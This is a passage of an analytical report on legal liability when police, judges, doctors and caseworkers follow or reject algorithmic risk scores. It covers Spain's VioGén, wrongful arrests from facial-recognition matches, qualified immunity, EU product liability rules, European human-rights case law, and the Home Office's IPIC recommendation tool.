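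The Audiencia Nacional dealt with the problem by using its judgement to award a round sum. Molina Sánchez proposes calculating the sum instead, using "loss of opportunity", which courts already apply in medical cases. The family would receive compensation in proportion to the chance of protection that was lost.

The figures come from a 2019 study whose lead author helped to create VioGén. The man attacked again in 13.6 percent of cases where the police took protective measures and in 38.7 percent of cases where they took none, which is 2.85 times as often. The study also gives the rate of repeat attacks under protection at each risk level, which is 22.4 percent for women at high risk. Multiplying that by 2.85 gives an estimated 63.84 percent without protection. The difference is 41.44 percentage points, so the state would pay 41.44 percent of full damages if it had wrongly left a high-risk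 woman unprotected. The same calculation gives 26.83 percent for a woman who should have been rated low risk and 54.95 percent for one who should have been rated extreme risk.

The subtraction seems wrong for a woman who brings a claim, because she has already been attacked. On these figures, about 638 of 1,000 unprotected women at high risk would suffer another attack. With protection 224 would, so protection would have spared 414. The claimant is one of the 638, so the chance that protection would have spared her is 414 out of 638, or about 65 percent. Because Molina Sánchez applies the same ratio throughout, the figure is 65 percent at every risk level. A court that asked only whether protection would more likely than not have prevented the attack would then award full damages in all these cases.

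This evidence is not yet solid enough to decide a real claim. The comparison group without protection was small, for ethical reasons, and the women in it may have differed in other ways. The rates also cover all repeat violence, while the families in court are usually complaining about a killing. For the lethal-risk calculation, Molina Sánchez instead uses its 84 percent success rate in detecting the gravest cases, and treats that as near-certainty that proper action would have prevented the harm. But detecting a danger isn't the same as stopping it. According to AIthropology Lab, the man breached a restraining order already in force in eight of this year's killings up to 23 November.

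Evidence is also an obstacle for claimants, because the ministry holds the completed form, the record of any change to the score and the patrol logs. Only 35 percent of the women Eticas interviewed knew their risk score. Molina Sánchez therefore wants the administration to bear the burden of justifying the risk level and showing that officers applied the measures.

### What Spain has changed since

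The ministry replaced the software with VioGén-2 in October 2024. A new protocol took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). According to a summary by the trade union confederation CCOO, the protocol abolishes the "no apreciado" level and leaves four levels, from low to extreme. In 2016, a woman rated "no apreciado" who had no court order got the same advice as anyone reporting a crime, and the procedure set no date for reassessing her case. The lowest level now requires a reassessment at least every ninety days. Officers must also tell the woman her level and the main indicators behind it, so a future claimant should at least know what the police concluded.

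Critics think the scores are still too low. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reported that the Madrid regional government demanded an urgent review of the algorithms in October 2026 because only 1 percent of active cases were at high or extreme risk. That percentage alone can't show that the scores are too low, since the right share depends on how many women are in grave danger. In December, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported that the ministry was preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from dozens of murders and attempted murders. The current caretaker government will leave the decision to its successor.

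### Arrests on a mistaken face match

Facial recognition errs in the other direction, by flagging innocent people. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces, so it usually returns someone even when the suspect is not in the database.

In 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. A Michigan State Police analyst ran a blurry still from the shop's camera through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. According to the report sent to Detroit, the match was an investigative lead and did not give probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American police need for an arrest. A detective arranged for a security contractor to view the photograph among five others. She had watched the video but had never seen the thief in person, and she picked Williams.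 The detective obtained a warrant on that basis, and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

The second identification was not independent evidence, because the software had already searched millions of faces for one resembling the man in the video. Anyone asked to choose the closest of six faces to the same video would probably choose the one the software had found, even if that person was innocent.

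Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective, but not the software's supplier. The city settled *Williams v. City of Detroit* in June 2024 for $300,000. It also agreed to audit its earlier cases and to bar its police from arresting anyone on a match alone, or going straight from a match to a photo line-up without other evidence linking the person to the crime. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The terms included no discipline for the detective, although the police chief at the time had publicly blamed sloppy investigation for the arrest.

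Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Facial-recognition software had matched her face, and the victim had picked her out of a photo line-up. The surveillance footage did not show a pregnant woman. A new police chief said that the lead investigator had broken several department policies and that the facial-recognition policy had not been the problem. Woodruff sued, but a federal judge ruled for the detective in August 2025.

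The same sequence has occurred in other cities. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a face match and a victim's identification. He was about eight inches taller and some 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away. He spent more than two days in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case that July. His public defenders asked the city's police watchdog to investigate how the department uses the technology. In North Dakota, Fargo police relied on a face match in a bank-fraud case and obtained a warrant for Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2025, after her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time. To be compensated, Williams or Lipps would need a settlement or a successful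 lawsuit, and the law makes a lawsuit hard to win.

### Suing the officer, suing the city

Section 1983, a federal statute from 1871, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights, for example by arresting them without probable cause. But police can have probable cause to arrest the wrong person. A victim's identification is often enough, even when software selected whose photograph the victim would see.

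Even if the arrest was unlawful, the officer can plead qualified immunity. Under the modern form of this doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), officials owe no damages unless they violated a right so clearly established that a reasonable person would have known of it. The right not to be arrested without probable cause is clearly established, but the parties can still dispute whether earlier decisions made it obvious that these particular facts fell short, and few decisions involve facial recognition. A warrant gives the officer further protection. She generally loses immunity only if no reasonable officer would have applied for the warrant on that evidence, or if she misled the judge who issued it. Robert Williams's lawyers argued that the detective misled the judge by leaving the weaknesses of the match and the witness out of his warrant request.

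A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but a claimant suing it under Section 1983 must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. The Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that a city is not liable merely because it employs the person who broke the law. Poor training can count as a policy, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights.

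Together, these two defences can defeat a claim by someone the police plainly arrested by mistake. A city that gives its detectives facial recognition without rules for using it is exposed to a claim. Once the city adopts a sensible written policy, it can blame the detective for ignoring the policy, and the detective may be immune. The Detroit settlement makes the next such claim there a little easier, because the city has made a specific written commitment.

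People harmed by federal officers, including border officers, have even less scope to sue the officer personally. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow a constitutional damages claim against a Border Patrol agent. An injured person can sometimes sue the United States instead for ordinary wrongs such as false arrest, and the government then pays any damages. Judges who follow a risk score are even better protected, because American law gives them absolute immunity from damages for their judicial decisions.

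### Who actually pays

When officers do lose or settle, someone else nearly always pays for them, which lawyers call indemnification. For *Police Indemnification* (2014), UCLA law professor Joanna Schwartz asked police departments across the United States for their payment records from 2006 to 2011. In 44 of the largest departments, people suing over civil-rights violations recovered about $735 million, of which officers paid 0.02 percent. Officers contributed in roughly 0.4 percent of the cases that ended with a payment, typically about $2,000 and never more than $25,000. In the 37 smaller departments she studied, officers paid nothing. Employers often covered even officers they had disciplined or dismissed.

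The records are old, and they cover all kinds of police misconduct rather than arrests based on software. Still, a detective who trusted a face match and obtained a warrant is a more sympathetic candidate for indemnification than most officers in the sample. Colorado has since tried to change the pattern with a 2020 law under which an officer who did not act in good faith can owe up to 5 percent of a judgment or $25,000, whichever is less.

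Schwartz also doubts that qualified immunity does much to protect officers' savings, because indemnification already protects them. But immunity can prevent the injured person from being paid by anyone. Her later study of five federal court districts found that courts dismissed only 3.9 percent of the cases in which defendants could have raised qualified immunity because of it. That figure leaves out people who never sued because a lawyer expected to lose.

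Much of Europe reaches a similar result by statute. In Spain, the injured person must claim compensation from the administration and cannot sue the official for it. After paying, the administration is supposed to recover the money from an official who acted intentionally or with serious fault or negligence. Germany's constitution makes the state liable and lets it recover the money from the official only for intent or gross negligence. In England and Wales a claimant can sue a constable, but the chief officer is also liable for the constable's unlawful conduct on duty, and the police fund pays.

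The threshold for recourse protects an officer who follows a recommendation. In the Escarraman case, the ministry owed compensation even though the court accepted that the officers had complied with the protocol. Compliance would be a very strong defence against an accusation of *serious* negligence. An officer who had raised the risk level or falsified the answers would need a different defence. The case of the raised level falls under the European duty to protect life, which can make the state liable for ignoring a danger it knew about.

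### Are officers liable "personally and directly"?

Writing about border searches in 2019, Wagner said that police officers are held liable "personally and directly" for any mistakes, while no framework existed for holding the software's developers liable. The claim about officers is wrong for Spain and Germany, at least for compensation, because the official usually isn't the defendant. It is partly right for the United States. Williams and Woodruff each sued a detective by name, and a named defendant has to give evidence and wait years for a result. But if "liable" means having to pay, Schwartz's figures largely contradict the claim.

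The claim holds up better for consequences other than compensation. None of these arrangements protects an officer from prosecution if she commits a crime, and her employer can still discipline her. Both Detroit chiefs publicly blamed the investigators while defending, or at least keeping, the technology. Wagner may have meant liability in this wider sense, since he treats the liability assigned to a person as one sign that an organisation has put her there to take the blame.

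### Why the supplier is hard to reach

Wagner's remark about developers was more accurate, and an American case soon supported it. In 2017 a New Jersey court released a man charged with a gun offence after he was assessed with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a new crime. Christian Rodgers's mother alleged that the man shot her son dead days later. She sued the foundation that had developed the tool, arguing that the tool was a defective product.

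A federal appeal court rejected her claim in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020). New Jersey's product-liability statute doesn't define "product", so the court used a standard legal definition, under which a product is tangible property distributed commercially or something sufficiently similar. The foundation did not distribute the assessment commercially, and the assessment was not tangible. The court added that information, guidance and recommendations are not products, and that strict liability for them would raise free-speech problems. The decision is not a binding precedent. A company that sells its software could not rely on the lack of commercial distribution, but the court's other reasons would help it considerably. American courts have since become more willing to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the company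 behind the chatbot app Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to a risk score, because its whole function is to convey an opinion about someone.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have covered fault-based claims under national law, letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Member states and the Parliament never agreed on the directive, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

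The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the supplier was careless. If technical complexity makes either point too hard to prove, a court can presume it once the injured person has shown that it is likely. The supplier may also have to disclose evidence. Its liability stays the same even if someone else, such as an officer who failed to check the score, contributed to the harm.

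The directive covers only some of the harm a public decision can cause, though. It provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not for pure financial loss. Under its preamble, discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. A family refused benefits because of a faulty fraud score would therefore get nothing from the supplier under these rules. Nor would someone who spent a night in a cell because of a bad face match, unless this caused a recognised psychological injury.

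A death like González Escarraman's falls within the list, but the directive probably would not cover VioGén itself. It applies to products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity, and the ministry built VioGén for its own public work. If the ministry had bought the system, the family could try to claim against the supplier. They would have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A low score followed by a killing does not prove that, since every risk tool gives some low scores to people who are later attacked. The supplier would also probably argue that a score is information rather than a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument about a newspaper column, ruling that an incorrect health tip that had injured a reader did not make the newspaper defective. Software that calculates a score does more than a printed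 column, so a court will have to decide how far that reasoning applies to it under the new directive.

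## Who is liable when the officer rejects a recommendation?

Rejecting a recommendation does not by itself make an officer liable. If someone then comes to harm, the recommendation matters mostly as evidence, because the file shows that the agency was warned and when. Courts could also come to expect competent officers to follow a reliable system, and an officer who rejected its advice would then need a good reason. The leading judgments on both points concern warnings from people, and in none of them did the outcome depend on an officer's rejection of a computer's recommendation. The rules in those judgments are mostly settled, but applying them to risk scores is an inference.

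Most rejections at the border could never lead to a damages claim. If the hypothetical officer waves through a car with a score of 82 and the boot is full of drugs, no particular person can normally claim that she owed them a search. She may still face discipline. The legal risk is greater when the warning concerns danger to someone the authorities can identify, so the most useful law concerns domestic violence, prisons and hospitals.

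### What the authorities knew

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries including Britain, requires states to protect life. In 1988 a London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot the boy and killed his father. The police had known about the teacher's behaviour for months. The test for such cases comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Osman v. The United Kingdom*, decided ten years later. A state violates Article 2 if two things are true:

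- its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone else's crimes;
- they failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid that risk.

The family in *Osman v. United Kingdom* lost by seventeen votes to three. They listed opportunities the police had missed but could not point to a "decisive stage" at which the police knew or should have known that the family's lives were in danger.

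A risk score might supply that stage. Suppose a police system had rated the teacher an extreme danger to the Osmans six weeks before the shooting, and an officer had lowered the rating. The family could have pointed to a dated police record that named them as the target. The police could still have argued that the score was unreliable, but they could hardly have argued that nothing had alerted them to the danger. A score that nobody opened might count too, since the test covers what the authorities ought to have known. The claim would be against the state, so the officer would not be liable to the family under the Convention.

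Even if a family proves that the police had a warning, it must also prove that the risk was serious enough. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes an English appeal judge, Lord Phillips, who read *Osman* as requiring "a very high degree of risk". The UK Supreme Court was less demanding in *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012). It found a real and immediate risk to a psychiatric patient on home leave, although an expert had put her chance of suicide at only 5 to 20 percent. A score that gives a probability may therefore help a family more than the word "high", whose meaning is unclear until someone explains what the tool predicts.

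### Why a low score is not a full defence

On 22 May 2012, an Austrian woman told the police that her husband had raped her and threatened to kill their children. That day the police barred him from the family's home and her parents' home. Three days later he shot their son at school.

In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights explained what *Osman* requires in domestic violence cases. The authorities must carry out a risk assessment that is "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive". To be autonomous and proactive, they must ask questions and seek information from other agencies rather than rely only on the victim's view of the danger. To be comprehensive, the assessment must cover the relevant risk factors. Standardised checklists can help officers cover them, but the court considered the judgement of well-trained officers essential in every case.

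If the assessment finds a real and immediate risk to life, the authorities must act. An officer who rejects a "high" score has in effect replaced the tool's assessment with her own, which a court will examine. If she spoke to nobody and checked nothing, the score would be strong evidence that the police had notice of the danger and did not look into it.

An officer who accepts a "low" score without looking further also risks liability. In *Kurt*, Austria's government argued that the mechanical use of a standard tool could not replace an individual evaluation. The court did not adopt that phrase, but its requirements support the same conclusion. The police could not defend themselves against a claim with a low score alone if the woman's medical records or the man's earlier convictions showed a higher risk.

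The judgment leaves officers considerable room. The state must make a proper effort but need not guarantee the result, and a court must judge that effort by what the authorities knew at the time. Austria won even though its police had followed no standardised risk-assessment procedure. The court accepted their assessment because they had questioned the whole family, photographed the mother's injuries and looked up the husband's record and any registered guns. So failing to follow a tool is not in itself a breach, and an officer who rejects a score after inquiries like these has a good defence.

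5 Essex's *Kurt v Austria*, a note by a set of London barristers, records that the vote was ten to seven. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Kurt v Austria* criticises the outcome and argues that an assessment that looked beyond the mother, together with a warning to the school, would have saved the boy. The court said that police should identify every potential victim and that the level of risk may differ between them. A software score for the danger to a woman may be a poor measure of the danger to her children, and an officer who treats it as covering the household would repeat the mistake of not looking beyond the mother.

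British police have had the low-score problem with a paper questionnaire, DASH, on which officers tick "yes", "no" or "don't know" before grading a case as standard, medium or high risk. Reuters' *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025) describes the case of Bethany Fields, who reported her former boyfriend's threats to kill her a month before he killed her. The police had not graded her as high risk. The police watchdog found that the officer was too inexperienced for the task and lacked supervision. It also criticised the form's "don't know" box for making officers less likely to establish a "yes".

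Reuters also cites a study of 350,000 incidents in which officers graded 96.3 percent of the high-risk cases as standard or medium risk. A police force that knows this figure would find it hard to argue that a medium grade had settled the matter.

A planned High Court claim may show how much weight a court gives a risk grade. According to *Working on Michaela Hall's case has shattered my belief in a system* (Knight, 2026), the probation service graded Hall's violent partner as medium risk when he left prison in 2021, and he killed her two weeks later. That night, two officers went to her house after a report that he was strangling her, but left when no one answered the door. On the way back, one remarked that she could imagine him covering Hall's mouth. Knight is a lawyer helping the family, and no court has yet ruled on her account. She does not say that software produced the grade. If her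 account is right, the medium grade would do little to help the police, because the emergency call and the officer's remark are much better evidence of what the officers knew.

### A low score in a Basque courtroom

The Basque police have used their own tool, the EPV, since 2009. It turns the answers to twenty questions into a score for the risk of severe violence. The police send the score to the judge, who sometimes has only an hour to decide whether to keep the man away from the woman.

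In a 2018 case, the EPV gave a woman's former husband a low score. He had been walking around her house and ringing the entryphone to frighten her and her daughter, which none of the twenty questions covered. The judge rejected the score and treated the case as high risk. A Basque judge later told researchers that he had repeatedly tried and failed to learn what the scores were based on, and that a suspect's lawyer could use a low score to argue against restrictions. So an officer or judge who rejects a recommendation in order to be stricter also creates evidence that the restricted man can use.

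The quality of that evidence depends on the tool. The EPV's designers tested it on 1,081 men whose partners had reported them, including 269 whose violence the police had classed as severe. At the recommended cutoff of 10 points, the EPV missed 140 of the severe cases. About 801 men scored below the cutoff, so 17 percent of them belonged to the severe group. The share in the whole sample was 25 percent, so a low score should reduce a judge's concern only a little.

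Even these figures cover violence that had already happened, so they don't show how well the EPV predicts the next attack. When the police leave questions unanswered, a revised version can fill the gaps with averages, and the judge sees no sign of this. Spanish law requires the judge to assess the danger personally. A judge who knew these limits would have good grounds for rejecting a low score, but one who knows only the score has to rely on the rest of the file.

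Rejecting a low score does not give the authorities extra powers. According to *Kurt*, detaining a suspect must still satisfy the ordinary law on detention, whatever the result of a risk assessment. If the evidence does not justify detention, the authorities have to consider milder measures, such as an order to stay away.

### Deliberate indifference in the United States

A rejected warning does much less to establish liability under American constitutional law. In 1984 a Wisconsin father beat his four-year-old son, Joshua DeShaney, so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. A county caseworker had recorded her suspicions of abuse on repeated visits, and later said she had known that someone would call one day to say he was dead. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the county had no constitutional duty to protect him from his father. Nobody disputed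 what the caseworker knew, and a high score from a computer would not have changed the result, because the state usually owes people no such duty unless it has locked them up or, in many federal courts, has created the danger itself.

Prisoners can sue, but they have to prove "deliberate indifference". Under *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), an official is liable only if she knew of a substantial risk of serious harm and disregarded it. She must have actually inferred the risk from facts she knew, so she is not liable merely because she should have inferred it.

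Suppose a jail's software flags a new prisoner as a suicide risk, and an officer rejects its recommendation to watch him constantly. If he kills himself, the flag is evidence that she was warned. Under *Farmer*, she can argue that she honestly thought the risk was slight, even if her reasons were poor. A jury may disbelieve her if the danger was obvious, and she cannot avoid liability by refusing to check what she strongly suspected. For people awaiting trial, several federal appeal courts apply a more objective test, closer to the one in *Osman*.

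The same phrase has a broader meaning in a claim that a city failed to train its staff, where an obvious danger can be enough without proof of what any manager thought. The general rules on training suggest that a series of suicides after officers rejected flags could be better evidence against the city than against any one officer.

### When following becomes the expected standard

An officer or a doctor who rejects good advice might also be careless, whatever she knew. Medicine has the most developed analysis of this. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines how American malpractice law would treat a doctor who receives a treatment recommendation from an AI. Its eight scenarios vary whether the AI recommends standard treatment, whether the recommendation is right, and whether the doctor follows it. In four of them the patient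 gets the right treatment and has nothing to sue over, and in the other four the patient is harmed.

| AI recommends | Doctor | What went wrong | Likely result under current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | Follows | Standard treatment was wrong for this patient | No liability |
| Standard treatment | Rejects | The doctor's unusual treatment was wrong | Liability |
| Unusual treatment | Follows | The unusual treatment was wrong | Liability |
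| Unusual treatment | Rejects | Standard treatment was wrong for this patient | No liability |

The doctor is liable when she gives an unusual treatment, and the AI's advice does not change the result in any row of the table. Malpractice law compares her with other competent doctors, so her safest course is to do what she would have done without the software.

This could change if competent doctors generally come to rely on such systems. HealthExec quotes Price and colleagues, who predict that relying on AI will probably become a defence well before doctors face liability for rejecting its advice. That order makes sense because American courts often protect a doctor whose practice is still shared by a respectable minority of the profession. Courts could therefore accept reliance on AI as a defence while still protecting doctors who keep to the old practice.

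Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that once machine diagnosis is demonstrably better than human diagnosis, existing law will require doctors to use it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, gives statistics less weight and would base legal responsibility on whether the institution has validated the system and can explain it. The disagreement is partly about what average accuracy can prove. A system that is right more often overall may still be wrong about an unusual patient, and that patient's doctor may have been able to tell.

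There is little case law to settle the question. As of 2024, no American court had squarely decided how an AI recommendation alters a doctor's duty. Juries may not follow the scholars' table, since the mock jurors in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) also gave weight to whether the doctor had accepted the AI's advice.

### What does not carry over to officials

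Unlike a doctor treating a patient, a police officer may owe a crime victim no duty of care. Joanna Michael rang the emergency number in 2009 because her former partner had attacked her and was coming back. The force that took the call gave it top priority, but the force that had to respond graded it lower, and he killed her before anyone arrived. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that the police had owed her no duty of care in negligence, but it let her family's claim under Article 2 go to trial. A British family complaining about a rejected warning will therefore usually have to meet the *Osman* test, which requires more than carelessness.

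In *Osman*, the court in Strasbourg criticised the English rule that shielded police operations from negligence claims. *Police’s Complete Immunity was Too Wide*, a summary of the judgment, says the court found an absolute bar disproportionate. The court backed away from that reasoning three years later, and *Michael* shows that little of it survived in English negligence law.

In the United States, qualified immunity is another obstacle to holding officers liable. No clear line of court decisions establishes when officers must follow a risk score, so the first officer sued for rejecting one would probably be immune for that reason alone. Judges are immune anyway, and employers nearly always pay when officers lose.

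The medical analysis transfers better to workplace discipline and to countries such as Spain, where the injured person claims against the administration. Recommendations could even become binding in practice sooner for officers than for doctors, because medical custom changes slowly, through the habits of a whole profession. An agency can change the expected conduct within a day by writing "follow the recommendation unless..." into its manual. Breaking the manual would not automatically be negligent or unlawful, but a disciplinary panel, or a court with jurisdiction over the claim, would have a definite standard to judge the officer against.

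### Rules for rejecting a score

In October 2022, two English forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, issued a record describing DARAT, a machine-learning tool intended to grade the risk of further domestic abuse. The tool was still in development, and officers were not using it for decisions. Under the plan, a supervisor would see DARAT's grade but decide the final risk level. The forces expected to require more evidence from officers to lower the grade than to raise it.

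It is reasonable to treat lowering a grade differently from raising one, because wrongly lowering it can leave someone in danger. But the rule would also make an officer who lowered a grade easier to criticise afterwards. Lowering a grade on a hunch would break a written rule, although raising it on the same hunch would not. The police records system would also hold the original grade.

A court would need to know how accurate that grade was. Measured against DARAT's definitions, the existing DASH process had graded 46.83 percent of cases correctly. An early version of DARAT did 20 percentage points better, so it was still wrong in about a third of cases. The forces also reported that it was nearly three times as sensitive as DASH to the most serious outcomes, so its warnings deserved attention, but an officer could easily be reasonable in rejecting one.

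"High risk" in DARAT also means something different from the real and immediate risk to life in *Osman*. It is a forecast that someone will commit one of a list of serious domestic offences within the follow-up period, including offences that cause serious mental harm. A woman could therefore be correctly graded "high" when her life is not at real and immediate risk. The forces themselves identified a risk that the model might change what professionals do in cases where they should have used their discretion.

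### What the officer writes down

The officer's written reasons are often the only evidence of her thinking apart from what she says after the harm. What she wrote can help protect her from liability or help establish it.

Suppose DARAT is in use and two supervisors each lower a grade from high to medium. One writes that the man has been in custody since the morning, that she has confirmed this with the jail, and that someone must reassess the case before his release. The other writes that the woman seemed calm and said she was not afraid. In both cases the man later attacks the woman. The first entry shows an inquiry, a fact the model may not have had, and a plan, which helps a court judge the decision without hindsight. The second shows that the supervisor saw the warning and relied on the victim's view of the danger, which is not enough under *Kurt*. Without the second entry, the police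 might have argued that the supervisor had considered other things.

The second entry could be less damaging in an American prison case. If a jail officer wrote that a flagged prisoner seemed calm, her note would prove that she had read the flag, but it would also support her claim that she honestly thought the risk was slight. Under *Farmer*, a sincere mistake can be a defence. The European "ought to have known" standard leaves much less room for that defence.

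Recording no reasons also carries risk, because the score stays on file and the court is left with a warning and no explanation. *Kurt* treats some basic record of the risk assessment as important, partly so that other agencies can act on it. In medicine, Berz finds that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. By analogy, a police force that kept the score but gave officers nowhere to record their reasons might have to answer for the missing reasons.

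## What makes officers accept recommendations when no rule requires it?

Most officers are legally free to reject a recommendation, and they seldom pay compensation whichever way they decide. Yet many seem to accept almost all of the software's recommendations. Wagner attributes this to the conditions they work in, using police searches of airline passengers as an example.

In the searches Wagner describes, software combines booking records with other data, including social media data bought from private companies, and estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to a certain group of criminals. The police choose how high that probability must be before they check someone. An officer can in theory ignore the resulting lead, but Wagner thinks she will almost always follow it, partly because she has little time. Frontex, the EU's border agency, has said that a border guard has on average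 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner doubts that guards get much longer to assess a computer's output.

The 12-second figure is for an ordinary check at the booth. Airlines send passenger records before the plane lands, so a colleague may already have reviewed the match, as EU law now requires. That review could make the match more reliable, but it wouldn't make the officer at the booth any freer to reject it, because she would have 12 seconds to disagree with both the software and the colleague.

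Wagner's other reason is that each search also tests the system. The police use the results to check whether they are targeting the right people, and a search that finds nothing is as informative as one that finds drugs. Suppose the software flags 100 passengers, of whom 20 are carrying drugs. If officers search all 100, 20 percent of the searches succeed. If they let 30 go because they look harmless, and all 30 are innocent, the success rate rises to 20 out of 70, or 29 percent, although the software is no better. A police force that wants to measure the software's accuracy therefore has a legitimate reason to discourage officers from using their judgement. It would also have to search some unflagged passengers to learn whom the software misses.

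Wagner bases his claim that officers would hardly ever ignore a lead on conversations with people who knew the subject, and he gives no count of how many leads officers followed. Canada's targeting officers approved only a small share of the passengers they assessed, so people who screen travellers don't always accept what they receive. But those officers could research each passenger first, and nobody was in front of them waiting for an answer.

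### Britain's one-click tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that makes accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it. IPIC searches immigration records and suggests what staff should do next, using rules the ministry developed internally. ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the data protection regulator's ruling on a request for documents about the tool, records the ministry's account of how these rules work. Each "business rule" includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities. The caseworker then sees the cases in order of priority, each with an immigration action to consider, and accepts or rejects the recommendation.

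The Home Office and Privacy International, a London campaign group, disagree about what IPIC's recommendations cover. The Home Office told the ICO that the tool only suggests which case a caseworker should move forward, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about the tool. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, the training materials refer to recommendations about bail conditions, "returns" (removals from the country) and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit the right to stay. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a suggestion to consider removing someone next is not a decision to remove them, provided that the caseworker really does consider it.

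A caseworker can accept a recommendation with one click, but she must write an explanation to reject a recommendation for a return. She also has less time to change her decision after accepting than after rejecting.

Asking for reasons is sensible, because they can help developers find where a rule goes wrong and help the caseworker if someone later questions her decision. But it is odd to ask for them only when a caseworker rejects a recommendation. Accepting a recommendation for a return is more likely to harm the migrant than rejecting it, yet acceptance leaves no explanation on the file. If the ministry wanted reasons mainly to check decisions later, it would need them most for acceptances.

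A related tool leaves the reviewer even fewer options. The Home Office makes some migrants on bail wear GPS ankle tags and reviews each case every three months. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool recommends whether the person should keep the tag or move to a device they carry and use for periodic biometric checks. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the reviewer can only accept or reject the recommendation. An automatic "harm score" also sets the minimum time on the tag. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* cites Home Office figures showing that staff used the tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. That is about 21 a day, but without knowing how many staff did them, we can't tell how much time each review got.

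The Home Office defended IPIC against criticism by telling the ICO that the tool applies written rules and is not trained on data, that staff make the decisions, and that the ministry encourages them to reject unsuitable recommendations. It sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, because a member of staff still has to enter the action in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this account when deciding whether the ministry could keep parts of the documents secret, but it did not rule on whether caseworkers review the recommendations properly.

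The lack of training data hardly matters here, because a caseworker can follow a simple written rule as unthinkingly as she follows a machine-learning model. The extra step in the casework system matters more because it gives her a second chance to stop, though she may treat it as data entry once she has accepted the recommendation. The absence of targets removes one obvious pressure, but she still has to write the explanation.

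Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools on 18 August 2025. It argues that "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some of the resulting decisions may in effect be solely automated. It wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using the tools to process personal data. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, records no outcome, and the ICO does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the tools the Home Office was trialling or using.

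Nobody seems to have published how often caseworkers accept IPIC's recommendations. The design clearly makes accepting easier than rejecting, but its effect on caseworkers' decisions remains unknown without that figure and, preferably, a comparison with a version that treats both choices alike.

### Paperwork and caseload

Informal pressure, as this report uses the term, is anything other than a legal duty that makes rejecting a recommendation harder or riskier for the officer than following it. Filling in a text box for each rejection takes little time, but the time adds up over many cases. Suppose a caseworker has seven hours to review 60 recommendations, or seven minutes for each, and rejecting one takes five extra minutes of typing. If she rejects one in five, her average rises to eight minutes and she finishes about 52 cases. A colleague who accepts every recommendation finishes all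 60, and their manager can notice the difference even without a target for acceptances.

On a quiet day, the same explanation would be almost no burden to her. An agency can therefore increase the pressure by leaving posts empty, without changing the software. Privacy International similarly warned in 2024 that targets and backlogs could lead officials to rubber-stamp IPIC's recommendations, though it gave no figures for how long they spend on each one.

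From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help each person could receive. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. Kuziemski and Misuraca (2020), in *AI Governance in the Public Sector*, link this to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. Because the last of these is trust in the software, the acceptance rate should not be attributed to pressure alone.

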